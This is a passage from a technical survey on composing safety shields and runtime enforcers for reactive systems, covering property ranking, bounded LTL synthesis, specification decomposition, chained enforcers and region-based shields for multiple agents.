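Another option is to rank the properties and, in a conflict, ignore the lowest-ranked shields until the others have an action in common. If property 1 ranks higher in the five-state system, the controller takes b at s1 and moves to y. This violates property 2, but property 1 still holds forever. The highest-ranked property always keeps its guarantee, because its shield allows every action the controller takes. A lower-ranked property loses its guarantee if the controller ever ignores its shield. In this example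 the violation was avoidable, since taking b at s0 would have satisfied both properties, so it makes sense to repair the shields first and rank the properties only if the repair deletes the initial state.

In systems with continuous variables, engineers often express a ranking through slack variables, which let the controller exceed a constraint for a penalty. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) uses one collision constraint for each pair of missiles. Each constraint ensures safety on its own, but several at once may conflict. The method penalizes exceeding the critical constraints heavily, so that the controller mainly violates the others. This makes violating a critical constraint unlikely but does not rule it out. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) goes further by keeping some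 constraints strict and proving, under certain assumptions, a limit on how far the controller can exceed the softened ones, which guarantees a weaker version of those constraints.

Designers can also weaken a property explicitly. If they do this before the system runs, they only need to recompute the shield for that property and repeat the repair. The result fully guarantees the weaker specification. In the hot-water tank, an engineer might shorten the three-second rule, which only protects the valve from wear, and keep the overflow limit unchanged.

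*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) resolves a conflict between two features of a drone's autopilot by temporarily weakening the requirements of one of them during operation. The requirements are written in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously. In tests with the open-source autopilot PX4, the method resolved conflicts while the features continued to satisfy the weakened requirements. The original requirements are not guaranteed while they are weakened.

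The remaining guarantees depend on which requirements the designer treats as negotiable. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) describes a car waiting at a red light while an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The only strict requirement is to stay within the drivable area. The rule against using the emergency lane and two requirements for safety around other road users are negotiable. The method looks for compromises in which no violation can be reduced without increasing another. The solution it finds breaks the lane rule by more than the minimum and keeps violations of the safety requirements at or near zero for as long as possible. This seems sensible in an emergency, but it does not guarantee that the car will avoid a collision.

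The designer can also leave the specification as it is, report that no shield can enforce it and look for the reason. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the system does not run until someone has corrected the specification. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) generate such explanations in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*. In one of their examples, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the system answers with an integer y. Under one rule, if x is below 2, y must be above 1 at the next step. Under the other, if x is at least 2, y must be below x. The system can satisfy either rule alone, for instance with y = 2 for the first and y = x − 1 for the second. But if the environment picks 1 and then 2, the second y must be both above 1 and below 2, which is impossible for an integer.

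This explanation is "unconditional", because the environment's moves defeat the system whatever it does. In a "conditional" explanation, the environment's moves depend on what the system has done so far. To find either kind, the method writes out the specification for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to check whether the environment can force a violation within them. Any explanation it finds proves that no shield exists. If a safety specification has no shield, a conditional explanation of some finite length always exists, but an unconditional one may not.

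Conditional explanations are much harder to compute than unconditional ones. Rodríguez and colleagues tested two versions of each of eight industrial benchmarks. Translating a specification into Boolean form took 3 to 7 seconds, and searching for an unconditional explanation of up to 100 steps took another 8 to 14 seconds. Searching for a conditional explanation of up to 10 steps took between 6 and 90 minutes, and half of the searches for explanations of up to 20 steps produced no result.

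The two kinds of explanation can point to different faults in a specification. For a drone flying in wind, Rodríguez and colleagues describe an unconditional explanation in which the wind is too strong for any controller. In a conditional one, the drone recovers from one gust, but a stronger gust from the opposite direction then pushes it into an obstacle. This shows the developers that their model lets the wind reverse unrealistically from one step to the next. They can rule out such reversals and try to compute the shield again, but its guarantee will then hold only if the real wind behaves as they assumed.

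## Splitting temporal-logic specifications

The repair in the previous section needs safety properties, each with a monitor that detects every violation. LTL formulas can also express liveness requirements, and then intersecting the shields is not enough, even if they never conflict. Suppose a controller chooses action a or action b at each step, under two requirements:

- a occurs infinitely often
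- b occurs infinitely often

As in the earlier liveness example, a step-by-step check never blocks an action, so each requirement's shield allows both actions at every step. Their intersection permits an endless run of a's, which violates the second requirement. If the solver instead returns one winning strategy per requirement, it may return "always a" and "always b". These never choose the same action, even though alternating between a and b would satisfy both requirements.

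The direct approach translates the whole conjunction into one automaton and solves a single game. But LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Synthesis for a long conjunction is often infeasible even if each conjunct is easy on its own.

### Turning liveness into safety with a bound

Filiot, Jin and Raskin described how to reduce LTL synthesis to a safety game in *An Antichain Algorithm for LTL Realizability* (2009), and made the method compositional in *Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis* (2010).

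The method first translates a conjunct into a universal co-Büchi automaton. This automaton can follow several threads through the same run, and some of its states are rejecting. The run satisfies the formula if every thread visits rejecting states only finitely often. For the formula "every request is eventually followed by a grant", each request starts a thread that visits a rejecting state at every step without a grant and ends when the grant comes. A request that is never granted therefore causes infinitely many visits.

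The next step is to choose a number K and require that no thread visits rejecting states more than K times. This is a safety property, because any violation occurs after finitely many steps. For each state of the automaton, the monitor stores only the highest number of rejecting visits among the threads now in that state, or −1 if no thread is there. The controller loses when any of these counters exceeds K. With n counters, there are at most (K + 3)ⁿ combinations of values.

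With K = 1, the controller in the request example may withhold a grant for one step. The counter is then 1, and the shield requires a grant at the next step. Here K works like a deadline, but in general it limits rejecting visits rather than time. For the formula "if requests come infinitely often, so do grants", the natural automaton counts the requests since the last grant, so the controller can wait indefinitely while no requests arrive.

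In the example with actions a and b, K limits how many steps in a row may pass without a, or without b. With K = 0, the two shields conflict at the first step. With K = 1, their intersection makes the controller alternate, and with K = 3, it may repeat an action up to three times. If a third action c must also occur infinitely often, deadlock removal is needed again. With K = 2, for example, starting with two a's makes b and c both due at the third step, so deadlock removal has to block the second a.

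### What the bound costs

A controller that wins the bounded game satisfies the original formula, because each thread visits rejecting states at most K times and so only finitely often. The converse holds only if K is large enough. Filiot and colleagues show that K = 2n(n²ⁿ⁺² + 1) is enough for an automaton with n states. Such a K exists because if any controller can satisfy an LTL formula, one with finite memory can, and the size of that memory limits how often a thread can visit rejecting states without doing so forever.

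With four automaton states, this value of K is already 8,388,616. In practice, the algorithm starts with a small K and raises it until the controller wins. All the examples Filiot and colleagues tried needed a K below 5. But if the controller loses with K = 5, it may still win with K = 6, so a loss does not prove that the formula is unrealizable (that no controller can satisfy it). The method is complete only for values of K that are far too large to use.

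The bound also makes the shield less permissive. The bounded game has a most permissive shield, but this shield forbids every run that exceeds the bound, including runs that satisfy the formula. Raising K makes the shield more permissive and the game larger. For many liveness requirements no value of K is best, as in the earlier example where there was always a less restrictive shield.

### Solving the conjuncts before combining them

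Universal automata make conjunction easy. A run satisfies all the conjuncts within the bound exactly when every thread in every conjunct's automaton stays within the bound. The automata can therefore run side by side, and the bounded game for the whole formula is the product of the bounded games for its conjuncts, so there is no need to build an automaton for the whole formula.

The algorithm solves each conjunct's game and keeps its most permissive shield, which Filiot and colleagues call the "master plan". It then forms the product of the games, keeps only the actions that all the master plans allow, and solves the smaller game that remains. The result is the most permissive shield for the full bounded game, for the same reason that repaired property shields match the monolithic one.

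Filiot and colleagues give two algorithms for solving the combined game. The forward algorithm starts from the initial position, follows only the actions that remain, and passes information about losing positions back to their predecessors. It never explores combinations that the controller cannot reach. The backward algorithm alternates between the combined game and its parts. One round on the combined game finds positions where the next step could lead to a conflict. The algorithm then removes an action from a part's local position if no combination with the other parts still allows it, and solves the parts again. It repeats these steps until nothing changes.

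Both algorithms also use an ordering of the positions. If the controller can win with certain counter values, it can also win when some of those values are lower, because it then has more visits left. The solver can therefore store only the highest winning combinations of counter values.

In 2010, Filiot and colleagues tested a prototype written in Perl. Splitting made little difference on small formulas and sometimes slowed the program down. On the largest formula in a series of increasing size, the backward method took 686 seconds and the forward method 29 seconds when applied to the whole formula, while the compositional method took 4 seconds. They also tested a buffer controller from an IBM tutorial, with two senders and up to seven receivers, for which the tools of the time could not construct the automaton for the whole formula. The table gives the time in seconds to solve the games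 after the automata had been built, with K = 2 in every case.

| Receivers | Automaton states in total | All parts combined at once | Combined in pairs | Combined in an order chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 265 | 37 | 126 | 24 |
| 6 | 1,116 | 889 | 1,164 | 335 |
| 7 | 2,399 | 2,311 | timeout | 1,651 |

Combining the parts in pairs was slower than combining them all at once, so intermediate steps help only if they bring the right conjuncts together. These times are also for finding one controller, with a search that explores only some of the controller's options and stops once it finds a winning strategy. Computing a shield requires finding every safe action, so it can't use this shortcut and may take longer.

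### Strategy templates

Bounded games combine well because the bound removes the liveness. Anand and colleagues keep the liveness and describe winning strategies with a template. Their method applies to parity games, and so to any LTL formula. A template marks some of the controller's moves in the game graph:

- The controller must never take an *unsafe* move.
- It may take a *co-live* move only finitely often.
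- If the play visits the starting states of a *live group* of moves infinitely often, the controller must take moves from that group infinitely often.

Any strategy that obeys these marks wins the game. The proof follows the recursive algorithm that computes the marks. The unsafe marks keep the play out of the states where the controller would lose. If the play returns infinitely often to a smaller region that the algorithm has already solved, the co-live marks ensure that the play eventually stays there. The template for that region then satisfies the winning condition.

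Combining two templates on the same game graph means taking all the marks of both. In the opening example, the first template contains the live group {a} and the second contains the live group {b}. Together they require the controller to take each action infinitely often, but do not fix when. The combined template allows every run that satisfies both requirements, including alternation and runs in which the gaps between a's keep growing, whereas no bounded shield allows all of these runs.

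The combined marks may be impossible to obey. A conflict arises if some state has only unsafe or co-live moves, or if a live group has only such moves from one of its starting states. For example, the requirement "eventually only a" makes b co-live, which conflicts with the live group {b}. Here the requirements themselves are incompatible.

Other conflicts come from templates that are stricter than necessary. Suppose a courier robot can stay at home or go to a gate, where a guard either sends it home or detains it for a while first. The first requirement is that the guard detains the robot only finitely often, and the second is that the robot keeps returning to the gate until it has been detained once. A correct template for the first requirement could make the trip to the gate co-live, since the guard might detain the robot every time. But the second requirement makes the same trip a live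 group until the first detention. The robot can satisfy both requirements by going to the gate until the guard detains it and staying home afterward. A template that makes the trip co-live only after the first detention removes the conflict.

When templates conflict, the program therefore has to compute new ones before we can conclude that the specification is impossible. Searching for conflicts can also take a lot of computation. If each formula needs its own automaton, a conflict may depend on a combination of the automata's states, as it may with safety monitors.

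A template can block an unsafe move immediately, but it doesn't determine when the controller must take a live move it has been delaying. A complete shield needs an additional rule for this.

### Conjuncts that need no coordination

Sometimes the designer can solve the conjuncts separately, without ever combining the games. Finkbeiner, Geier and Passing (2021) give a condition for this in *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis*. The environment sets the input variables, and the controller sets the output variables. Two conjuncts are independent if they share no output variables.

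The test draws a graph whose nodes are the outputs and connects two outputs whenever they occur in the same conjunct. Conjuncts whose outputs are linked, directly or through other outputs, go into the same part. Take a water tank with the input "full" and the outputs "valve", "heater" and "lamp":

1. Always, if the tank is full, the valve is closed.
2. Always, if the heater is on, the valve is closed.
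3. Always, if the tank is full, the lamp eventually comes on.

The second conjunct links the valve and the heater, but no conjunct links either of them to the lamp, so conjuncts 1 and 2 form one part and conjunct 3 forms another. Adding a rule that the heater may run only while the lamp is on would link all three outputs and leave a single part.

The two parts of the tank specification share the input "full", but the whole specification still has a controller exactly when each part does. If each part has a controller, both can read the input and each can set its own outputs, so together they satisfy the whole specification. If one part has no controller, the environment has a way to violate that part, and it can do the same in the whole system by ignoring the other outputs.

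This also holds for shields. If the independent conjuncts are safety properties, each shield restricts different outputs, so any choice the first allows is compatible with any choice the second allows. The combined shield therefore needs no repair and is as permissive as the monolithic one. The liveness requirement in conjunct 3 creates no conflict either, because the lamp controller can satisfy it on its own.

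### When assumptions link the parts

Many specifications require the system to meet certain guarantees if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. To split the guarantees, the designer has to repeat all the assumptions for each one. If any assumption contains an output, every part then contains that output too, which links the parts. Dropping assumptions that a guarantee does not need makes the parts smaller and may separate them.

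Filiot and colleagues drop an assumption from a guarantee if the two share no variables. This is sound, because a controller that meets the guarantee under fewer assumptions also meets it under more. But it may make a realizable specification unrealizable. One of their examples assumes that requests come infinitely often, and requires the system to grant infinitely often but only directly after a request. If the assumption is dropped from the requirement to grant infinitely often, the controller must keep granting even if requests stop. The environment can then withhold requests until the controller breaks the other requirement by granting without one, and afterwards send requests forever so that the assumption still holds. In the experiments, dropping assumptions made one specification unrealizable in this way.

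Finkbeiner and colleagues ask when an assumption can be dropped without changing whether a controller exists. They give examples where dropping it does change this, even though the assumption and the guarantee share no variables.

The controller itself may be able to violate the assumption. Suppose the assumption is that an input i₁ and an output o₁ are both true at some point, and the guarantee is that an input i₂ and an output o₂ are always true. The controller can satisfy this specification by never setting o₁. Without the assumption, it would have to keep i₂ true at all times, which it can't do because the environment sets i₂. The algorithm therefore first uses a synthesis tool to check whether the controller could violate the assumptions. If it could, the tool has already found a controller for the specification, although probably not one the designer wanted.

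Assumptions can also link inputs so that one input gives the controller information about another. In another example, the controller must set an output at the first step to show whether the input i₁ will stay true forever. It can do this only because four assumptions together make another input, i₂, true at the first step exactly when i₁ will stay true. Some of these assumptions do not mention i₁, but the controller lacks the information it needs if any of them is dropped.

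Other conjuncts can also link an assumption to a guarantee that shares no variables with it. Suppose that o₁ and o₂ may never be true together, o₁ must always be the opposite of the input i, and o₂ must always be true if i is always true. Setting o₂ equal to i satisfies all three rules. Without the last rule's assumption, however, o₂ would always have to be true. Both outputs would then be true whenever i is false, which the first rule forbids. The final version of the algorithm therefore drops an assumption only if its variables appear in neither the guarantee nor the other conjuncts.

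A model of the physical system can have the same effect. In the tank example, an assumption about how the valve affects the water level would connect "valve" with "full". The lamp rule also uses "full", so the test would keep all three conjuncts together. The lamp controller doesn't need the assumption, but the test checks only which variables occur where. Shield specifications usually include such a model, so they may split less often than specifications for pure software or circuits.

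Finkbeiner and colleagues tested their algorithm on 346 benchmarks from a synthesis competition, of which 207 had more than one output. It split 39 of them and never needed more than 26 milliseconds. On these 39, splitting let the synthesis tools BoSy and Strix solve nine and five more benchmarks, respectively. After splitting, BoSy solved a benchmark for a buffer with three receivers in less than 28 seconds, although no tool in the 2021 competition had solved it within an hour. Splitting could slow down synthesis on small problems, and BoSy's time on one shift benchmark rose from 0.4 to 2.2 seconds.

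The researchers also built an exact test that works on the automaton instead of the formula. It takes two copies of the automaton, removes some of the outputs from one and the remaining outputs from the other, and checks whether the two resulting automata together accept only what the original accepts. This finds every split, including ones that are not apparent from how the formula is written. The test split 43 specifications, but it ran for more than an hour on 79 others without finishing.

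A specification can still be solvable in parts when its conjuncts share outputs. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis Using Mode Decomposition* (2023) splits a safety specification into modes described by the designer. The resulting controllers take turns rather than run simultaneously, and if every mode has a controller, so does the full specification. In *Compositional High-Quality Synthesis*, Dewes and Dimitrova split a system into components that rely on guarantees from one another. In their example, one component must set its output to true infinitely often, but never right after the other component's output was true. It can do this only if the other component guarantees that its own output will be false infinitely often.

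### The order of composition

If the conjuncts interact, the order in which a tool combines them can make a large difference. This is easiest to see with finite-horizon specifications, which describe runs that end, such as a single delivery. Each conjunct then has a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the finite runs satisfying it. Every such automaton has a unique smallest equivalent, so a tool can shrink each product before adding the next conjunct.

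Suppose each of ten lamps must light at some point in the first ten steps, and another rule keeps them all dark for the first nine. If the tool combines the lamp requirements first, the automaton has to record both the time and which lamps have already been lit, which takes 9,210 states even after minimization. Adding the darkness rule then reduces it to 12 states. If the tool instead starts with the darkness rule and adds the lamps one by one, the minimized automaton never has more than 12 states. With twenty lamps, the first order produces an automaton with over nine million states, while the second still needs only 12.

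Another choice is whether to solve the games before or after combining them. If the tool solves each conjunct's game first, it can delete that game's losing states, as with safety games. For the lamps this saves almost nothing, because the controller can satisfy each conjunct from every state in which that conjunct has not already failed. The tool must still solve the combined game, because a finite run must end when all the conjuncts are satisfied at once, and the separate strategies may satisfy them at different moments.

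Solving first works much better if an early conjunct rules out many states of a later one. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses this for vehicles that must avoid obstacles and obey limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Speed depends on the vehicle's last two grid positions, acceleration on the last three and jerk on the last four. A rule of order k therefore concerns a window of k + 1 positions, and the number of possible windows grows rapidly with k.

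The algorithm solves the position game first, then the speed game, then the acceleration game and so on. A window can be winning at one level only if removing its oldest position leaves a window that is winning at the level below. An action can be safe for the window only if it is safe for that shorter window. The algorithm therefore builds only windows that meet the first condition and tests only actions that meet the second.

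For example, suppose a car on cells 0 to 5 can stay put or move forward any number of cells. Cell 5 is a wall, the speed limit is two cells per step, and the speed may change by at most one per step. There are 56 windows of three positions in which the car never moves backward. The first two levels leave 12 winning pairs of positions, so the algorithm needs to consider only the 31 windows that end in one of these pairs. At the third level, it finds that a car reaching cell 4 from cell 2 cannot avoid the wall, because it can slow down only to speed 1. The shield therefore forbids moving from cell 2 to cell 4.

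Cano and colleagues prove that this procedure produces the same most permissive shield as solving the highest level directly. A separate calculation covers the first few steps of a run, before there are enough positions to evaluate all the limits. For a rule of order k, the shield stores k past positions, and the proposed next position completes the window. Some systems require all k. The researchers construct a game in which the controller sees a bit, passes through k − 1 identical cells and must then reproduce the bit. A shield that stores only the last k − 1 positions no longer has a record of the bit at that point.

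This fixed memory is possible because the rules concern only differences between recent positions. Shields for LTL modulo theories, which Cano and colleagues mention as related work, accept a wider range of temporal formulas over numbers and other data.

In tests on a two-dimensional grid, the benefit depended on how much the lower levels removed. On one large instance, the algorithm discarded about 89% of the windows at the start of each later level. It finished in 19 seconds using about 1 gigabyte of memory, compared with 48 seconds and about 2.5 gigabytes for the direct method. On a slightly longer grid with the same limits, it finished in 24 seconds, while the direct method exceeded the one-minute timeout. On that longer grid with a faster vehicle and looser limits, the lower levels removed nothing and neither method finished before the timeout.

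## Running several enforcers in series

The component shields described so far list the actions a controller may take. An enforcer instead receives one output from a system and edits it if it would violate a property, much as a post-shield does. Enforcers suit software or hardware that the designer cannot change, such as a component bought from another company. If there are many properties, the designer can build an enforcer for each and connect them in series, so that each enforcer edits the output of the one before. The designer can then add a property by adding another enforcer, but a later enforcer can undo an earlier one's correction.

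The problem is most pressing in synchronous reactive systems, such as pacemakers and traffic-light controllers. These systems run forever in steps called ticks, reading inputs and emitting outputs at every tick. An enforcer for such a system can't halt it or delay an output until the next tick.

### Editing an output within one tick

Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Enforcement of Reactive Systems using Synchronous Enforcers*, set out what such an enforcer must do. An event here is one tick's inputs and outputs together. Three of their requirements matter most for composition:

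- Soundness: the sequence of events that leaves the enforcer always satisfies the property.
- Transparency: if the events released so far, followed by the new event, satisfy the property, then the new event passes unedited.
- Instantaneity: for every event that arrives, exactly one event leaves in the same tick.

Transparency is defined over the events an enforcer releases rather than those it receives. A weaker rule that protected only error-free runs would let the enforcer edit every later output once the system had made a single error.

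The enforcer can edit the inputs if necessary, run the program on the result and then edit the program's outputs. Separate enforcers for inputs and outputs cannot enforce a property that links the two, such as "input B and output R never occur together". When the enforcer edits inputs, the property is guaranteed for the inputs that the program received, which may differ from those that the environment sent.

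Pinisetty and colleagues describe each property by an automaton with one error state, like the monitors used earlier. They prove that a property is enforceable exactly when every other state has at least one input-output combination that avoids the error state. An enforcer that can edit only outputs needs a safe output for every possible input in each of these states. If some states fail the condition, deadlock removal can still make the property enforceable, provided it does not remove the initial state.

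The researchers tested their enforcers on an embedded 1 GHz processor. The table shows the mean execution time for four of the programs.

| Program | Lines of code | Properties | Without enforcer | With enforcer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABO, a small test program | 28 | 1 | 1.00 µs | 1.37 µs | 37% |
| Traffic light | 171 | 3 | 4.04 µs | 4.71 µs | 17% |
| Pacemaker | 271 | 2 | 7.30 µs | 8.32 µs | 14% |
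| Pacemaker with a simulated faulty heart | 314 | 2 | 9.20 µs | 10.31 µs | 12% |

Part of the overhead comes from calling the program and is constant, so the percentage overhead falls as programs grow. In the last test, the enforcer made sure that signals for the heart's upper and lower chambers never coincided, whether they came from the heart or from the pacemaker. Recalls of pacemakers with faulty software led the group to study this application further in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

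### The first synthesized shields

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, had already built components that correct the outputs of a hardware design without delay. Their shields edit only outputs, and one shield enforces all the properties together. One example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road, with three properties:

1. The two roads never have green at the same time.
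2. If an emergency vehicle approaches, both roads have red.
3. Green never passes from one road to the other without both having red in between.

Suppose the farm road has green and the design switches green straight to the highway. The shield can give both roads red, and the highway is then allowed to have green at the next tick. If the shield kept the farm road green instead, it would have to correct the next output too if the design continued to give the highway green.

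Bloem and colleagues formalize this preference as *k*-stabilization. Once the design has made a violation unavoidable, the shield may deviate from the design's outputs for at most k consecutive ticks, including the current one. The synthesis tool starts with k = 1 and raises k until it finds a shield. For the traffic light, k = 1 is enough. If the design makes a second error during the recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer limits its deviations.

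After a correction, the shield cannot determine which allowed output a correct design would have emitted, so it tracks all the corresponding monitor states until later outputs narrow them down.

For some specifications, no k is large enough to guarantee recovery. Suppose a design must emit either "left" forever or "right" forever, but its first output is neither. The shield has to pick one, say "left". If the design then emits "right" at every tick, the shield must overrule it forever because of a single error. A later variant, the admissible shield, cannot guarantee recovery in such cases either, but it picks a correction that allows the earliest recovery if the design cooperates.

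Synthesizing a single shield for all the properties requires the product of their automata. Synthesis took a fraction of a second for the traffic light, but much longer for some sets of properties of an AMBA bus arbiter. One set of three properties, with 15 states in the product, took 65 seconds, and a set of four, with 18 states, took 242 seconds. Synthesis took more than an hour for three of the nine sets, although none of their products had more than 23 states. Bloem and colleagues expect critical properties to be few and simple in practice. When they are not, a chain of small enforcers is an appealing alternative to a single shield.

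### How one enforcer undoes another's correction

Suppose a system emits three bits, a, b and c, under two properties:

- Property 1: if a is 1, then b is 1.
- Property 2: b and c are never both 1.

The system emits 101, meaning a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. This violates property 1. Enforcer 1 sets b to 1, which gives 111 and violates property 2. Enforcer 2 then sets b back to 0, which restores 101 and the original violation. If enforcer 2 had set c to 0 instead, the output would have been 110, which satisfies both properties.

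In the reverse order, enforcer 2 runs first and must pass the output 101 unedited because it satisfies property 2. Enforcer 1 then sets b to 1, and the chain emits 111, which violates property 2.

| Order | Enforcer 1 | Enforcer 2 | Final output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | sets b | clears b | 101 | violates property 1 |
| 1, then 2 | sets b | clears c | 110 | satisfies both |
| 1, then 2 | clears a | no edit | 001 | satisfies both |
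| 2, then 1 | sets b | no edit | 111 | violates property 2 |
| 2, then 1 | clears a | no edit | 001 | satisfies both |

Every enforcer in the table is sound and transparent for its own property. When several edits are valid, the algorithm of Pinisetty and colleagues picks one arbitrarily, and their requirements don't make it pick one that suits another enforcer. Running the chain repeatedly doesn't help, because the output would alternate between 111 and 101 forever.

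A chain works if no enforcer's edits can break a property enforced earlier in the chain. If enforcer 1 runs first, the designer can make enforcer 2 always clear c, which property 1 doesn't mention. If enforcer 2 runs first, enforcer 1 can always clear a, which property 2 doesn't mention. A longer chain works if each enforcer can repair every violation of its own property by changing only bits that no earlier property mentions. Many sets of properties won't have an order that allows this.

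Properties with memory cause another kind of failure. In the traffic light example, suppose an enforcer for property 3 is followed by one for property 1. Both roads have red, and the design then gives both green. Property 3 restricts only how green passes from one road to the other, so its enforcer lets this output through and its monitor records "both green". The next enforcer changes the farm road to red, so only the highway has green. At the following tick, the design gives only the farm road green. The monitor for property 3 has no record that the highway alone had green, so both enforcers let the output through. Green has now passed directly from the highway to the farm road, which violates property 3.

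Giving both roads red would have satisfied both properties in every tick, so the two never conflicted within a tick here. The fault arose because the first monitor followed an output the system never emitted. To prevent this, the chain has to send its final output back to every monitor before the next tick.

### Enforcers that delay events

The main theorems on composing enforcers apply to systems that can tolerate delayed events. *Compositional Runtime Enforcement* (Pinisetty and Tripakis, 2016) studied such composition, and *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* (Pinisetty, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022) proves results for all regular properties, which are those a finite automaton can check. The enforcers in these papers delay events but never alter them. At any moment, an enforcer has released the longest initial part of its input that satisfies the property.

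Suppose a gateway must release at most three messages, and the number released must be even. If four messages arrive and the enforcer for the limit comes first, it passes on three, and the enforcer for even numbers releases two of these and holds the third. A monolithic enforcer for both properties would also release two. In the reverse order, the enforcer for even numbers passes on all four messages and the enforcer for the limit releases three, which is odd.

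The limit is a safety property, so every initial part of an allowed sequence is also allowed. The limit is therefore still met, whatever the second enforcer holds back. Evenness is not a safety property, because one message violates it and a second repairs the violation.

Two enforcers can also run in parallel on the same input, and the paper studies two rules for merging what they release. The table lists when each arrangement provably releases exactly what a monolithic enforcer would. A co-safety property is one that stays satisfied once it has been satisfied, such as "a login has occurred".

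| Arrangement | Equals the monolithic enforcer if |
|---|---|
| In series | the first property is a safety property, or both are co-safety properties |
| In parallel, releasing the shorter of the two results | both are safety properties, or both are co-safety properties |
| In parallel, releasing only when both results are the same | both are regular properties |

The last arrangement is the fallback when the others fail. Suppose one property requires an even number of messages and the other a multiple of three. When four messages have arrived, the first property's enforcer releases four and the second's releases three. The shorter output, three messages, violates the first property. Under the last arrangement, nothing leaves until six messages have arrived and both enforcers release all six.

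The proof for the series arrangement assumes at one point that reversing the order of the enforcers gives the same result. The gateway is a counterexample, but the proof never uses this assumption, so the theorem still holds.

*Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* proves that a chain behaves the same whether or not the second enforcer knows the first property. The second enforcer could use that knowledge to release an event early only if the first property guaranteed that a suitable continuation would follow. But the first enforcer's output always satisfies the first property already, so the output may end there, and the second enforcer can't count on any continuation.

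These theorems do not hold for enforcers that edit. Both properties in the three-bit example are safety properties, so delaying enforcers would work in either order, but editing enforcers failed in both orders. Delaying enforcers output initial parts of the same sequence, so one output always extends the other, and shortening a sequence cannot violate a safety property. With editing enforcers, neither output need extend the other. For example, given 101, enforcer 1 might change it to 111 while enforcer 2 leaves it unchanged, and neither output satisfies both properties.

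### Passing sets along the chain

An enforcer that passes on one corrected output discards the other outputs its property allows. Each enforcer can instead receive a set of outputs, remove those that violate its property, and pass on the rest. In the three-bit example, property 1 allows six of the eight possible outputs. Property 2 rules out two of these, leaving 000, 001, 010 and 110.

A final step picks one output from the set. If the system's own output is still in the set, transparency requires picking it. Otherwise, the final step can pick the closest alternative. For 101 this is 001, which changes only one bit. If the enforcers may not edit bit a, 110 is the only choice. The order of the enforcers no longer matters, because intersecting the sets gives the same result in any order.

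This amounts to intersecting the masks of property shields. It finds a common output whenever one exists in the current tick, but the designer still has to remove deadlocks beforehand.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Certifiable Distributed Runtime Assurance* (2017) defines an enforcer by a set of safe commands for each state, like a shield's mask. Another Carnegie Mellon presentation from 2017 uses priorities to combine several enforcers for the same actuators and reports experiments with drones. It encodes the enforcers as logical formulas for an automatic solver. Formulas are useful because listing a set soon becomes impractical. With 20 output bits, a list needs 1,048,576 entries, one for each possible output.

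As a compromise, an enforcer can pass on a few candidates. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury observe that research on enforcement had not settled how to choose among several valid corrections. In *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces* they propose monitors that compare these corrections and select the best, and they develop the idea in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (2023). In a chain of enforcers, however, a short list may omit every output that the later enforcers would accept. If enforcer 1 passed on only 111 and 011, enforcer 2 would have to reject both.

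Passing single values between enforcers is enough when the properties concern different outputs, or when the designer has shown that later edits preserve the earlier properties. It may also be the only option for enforcers that are already built to accept and return one output. In other cases, the enforcers should exchange sets of outputs, or formulas that describe those sets.

More recent work addresses systems with many security policies. In *Incremental Security Enforcement for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Panda, Baird and colleagues (2023) developed a compositional method for adding policies as new attacks appear. In a drone swarm case study, compile time, compiled size and execution time grew linearly with the number of policies. In *Scalable Security Enforcement for Cyber Physical Systems*, Baird, Panda and colleagues (2024) moved the enforcers into hardware and ran them in parallel to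 protect a 3D printer. The number of logic elements and registers also grew linearly with the number of policies, whereas the state space of a monolithic enforcer grows exponentially.

Baird and colleagues also reached higher clock frequencies than existing serial approaches. In a serial circuit, a signal must pass through every enforcer within one tick, so each additional enforcer lengthens the shortest possible tick. Enforcers that produce sets avoid this wait because they can compute them simultaneously. For three output bits, each enforcer could send eight bits, one for each possible output, and eight AND gates would compute the intersection.

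## Splitting the state space into regions or submodels

Shields for regions or submodels may all enforce the same rule, each in its own part of the state space, whereas property shields and enforcers each cover the whole system and enforce different rules. When the state space is split, difficulties arise mostly at the borders, where an agent passes from one shield to the next.

### Factored shields for several agents

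In the method of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, a factored shield belongs to a region rather than to an agent. Agents join it when they enter the region and leave it when they go. The designer prepares the shields in three steps:

1. Divide the space into regions so that every position an agent can occupy lies in at least one of them.
2. For each region, build a safety game that records the positions of the agents inside and treats all others as "outside". Besides the usual moves, the game has the actions "join" and "leave", which any agent may request at a border.
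3. Solve each game. Its size depends on how many agents the shield must be able to monitor at once.

The games allow for any combination of agents, so the designer doesn't have to recompute a shield when different agents arrive. At each step, each shield checks the joint action of the agents in its region and replaces unsafe actions with a default, such as "stay". An agent can cross a border only if the shields of both regions allow it. Every agent whose action is changed by a shield receives a penalty, which the learner can use to avoid such actions.

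### One border crossing

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the method with a corridor of six cells. Shield 1 covers cells 1 to 3, and shield 2 covers cells 4 to 6. The agents must never share a cell or pass through each other. Suppose agent A is on cell 3, and agent B tries to move left from cell 4 onto cell 3. Whether shield 1 can let B enter its region depends on what A does in the same step.

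| A's action | Cell 3 after A's action | Shield 1's answer to B |
|---|---|---|
| stay | occupied | reject |
| move left to cell 2 | free | allow |
| move right to cell 4 | free only if shield 2 admits A | reject |

In the last row, A might have to stay on cell 3, so shield 1 can't give that cell to B. Shield 2 can't give cell 4 to A for the same reason. Both agents stay where they are, which also prevents them from passing through each other.

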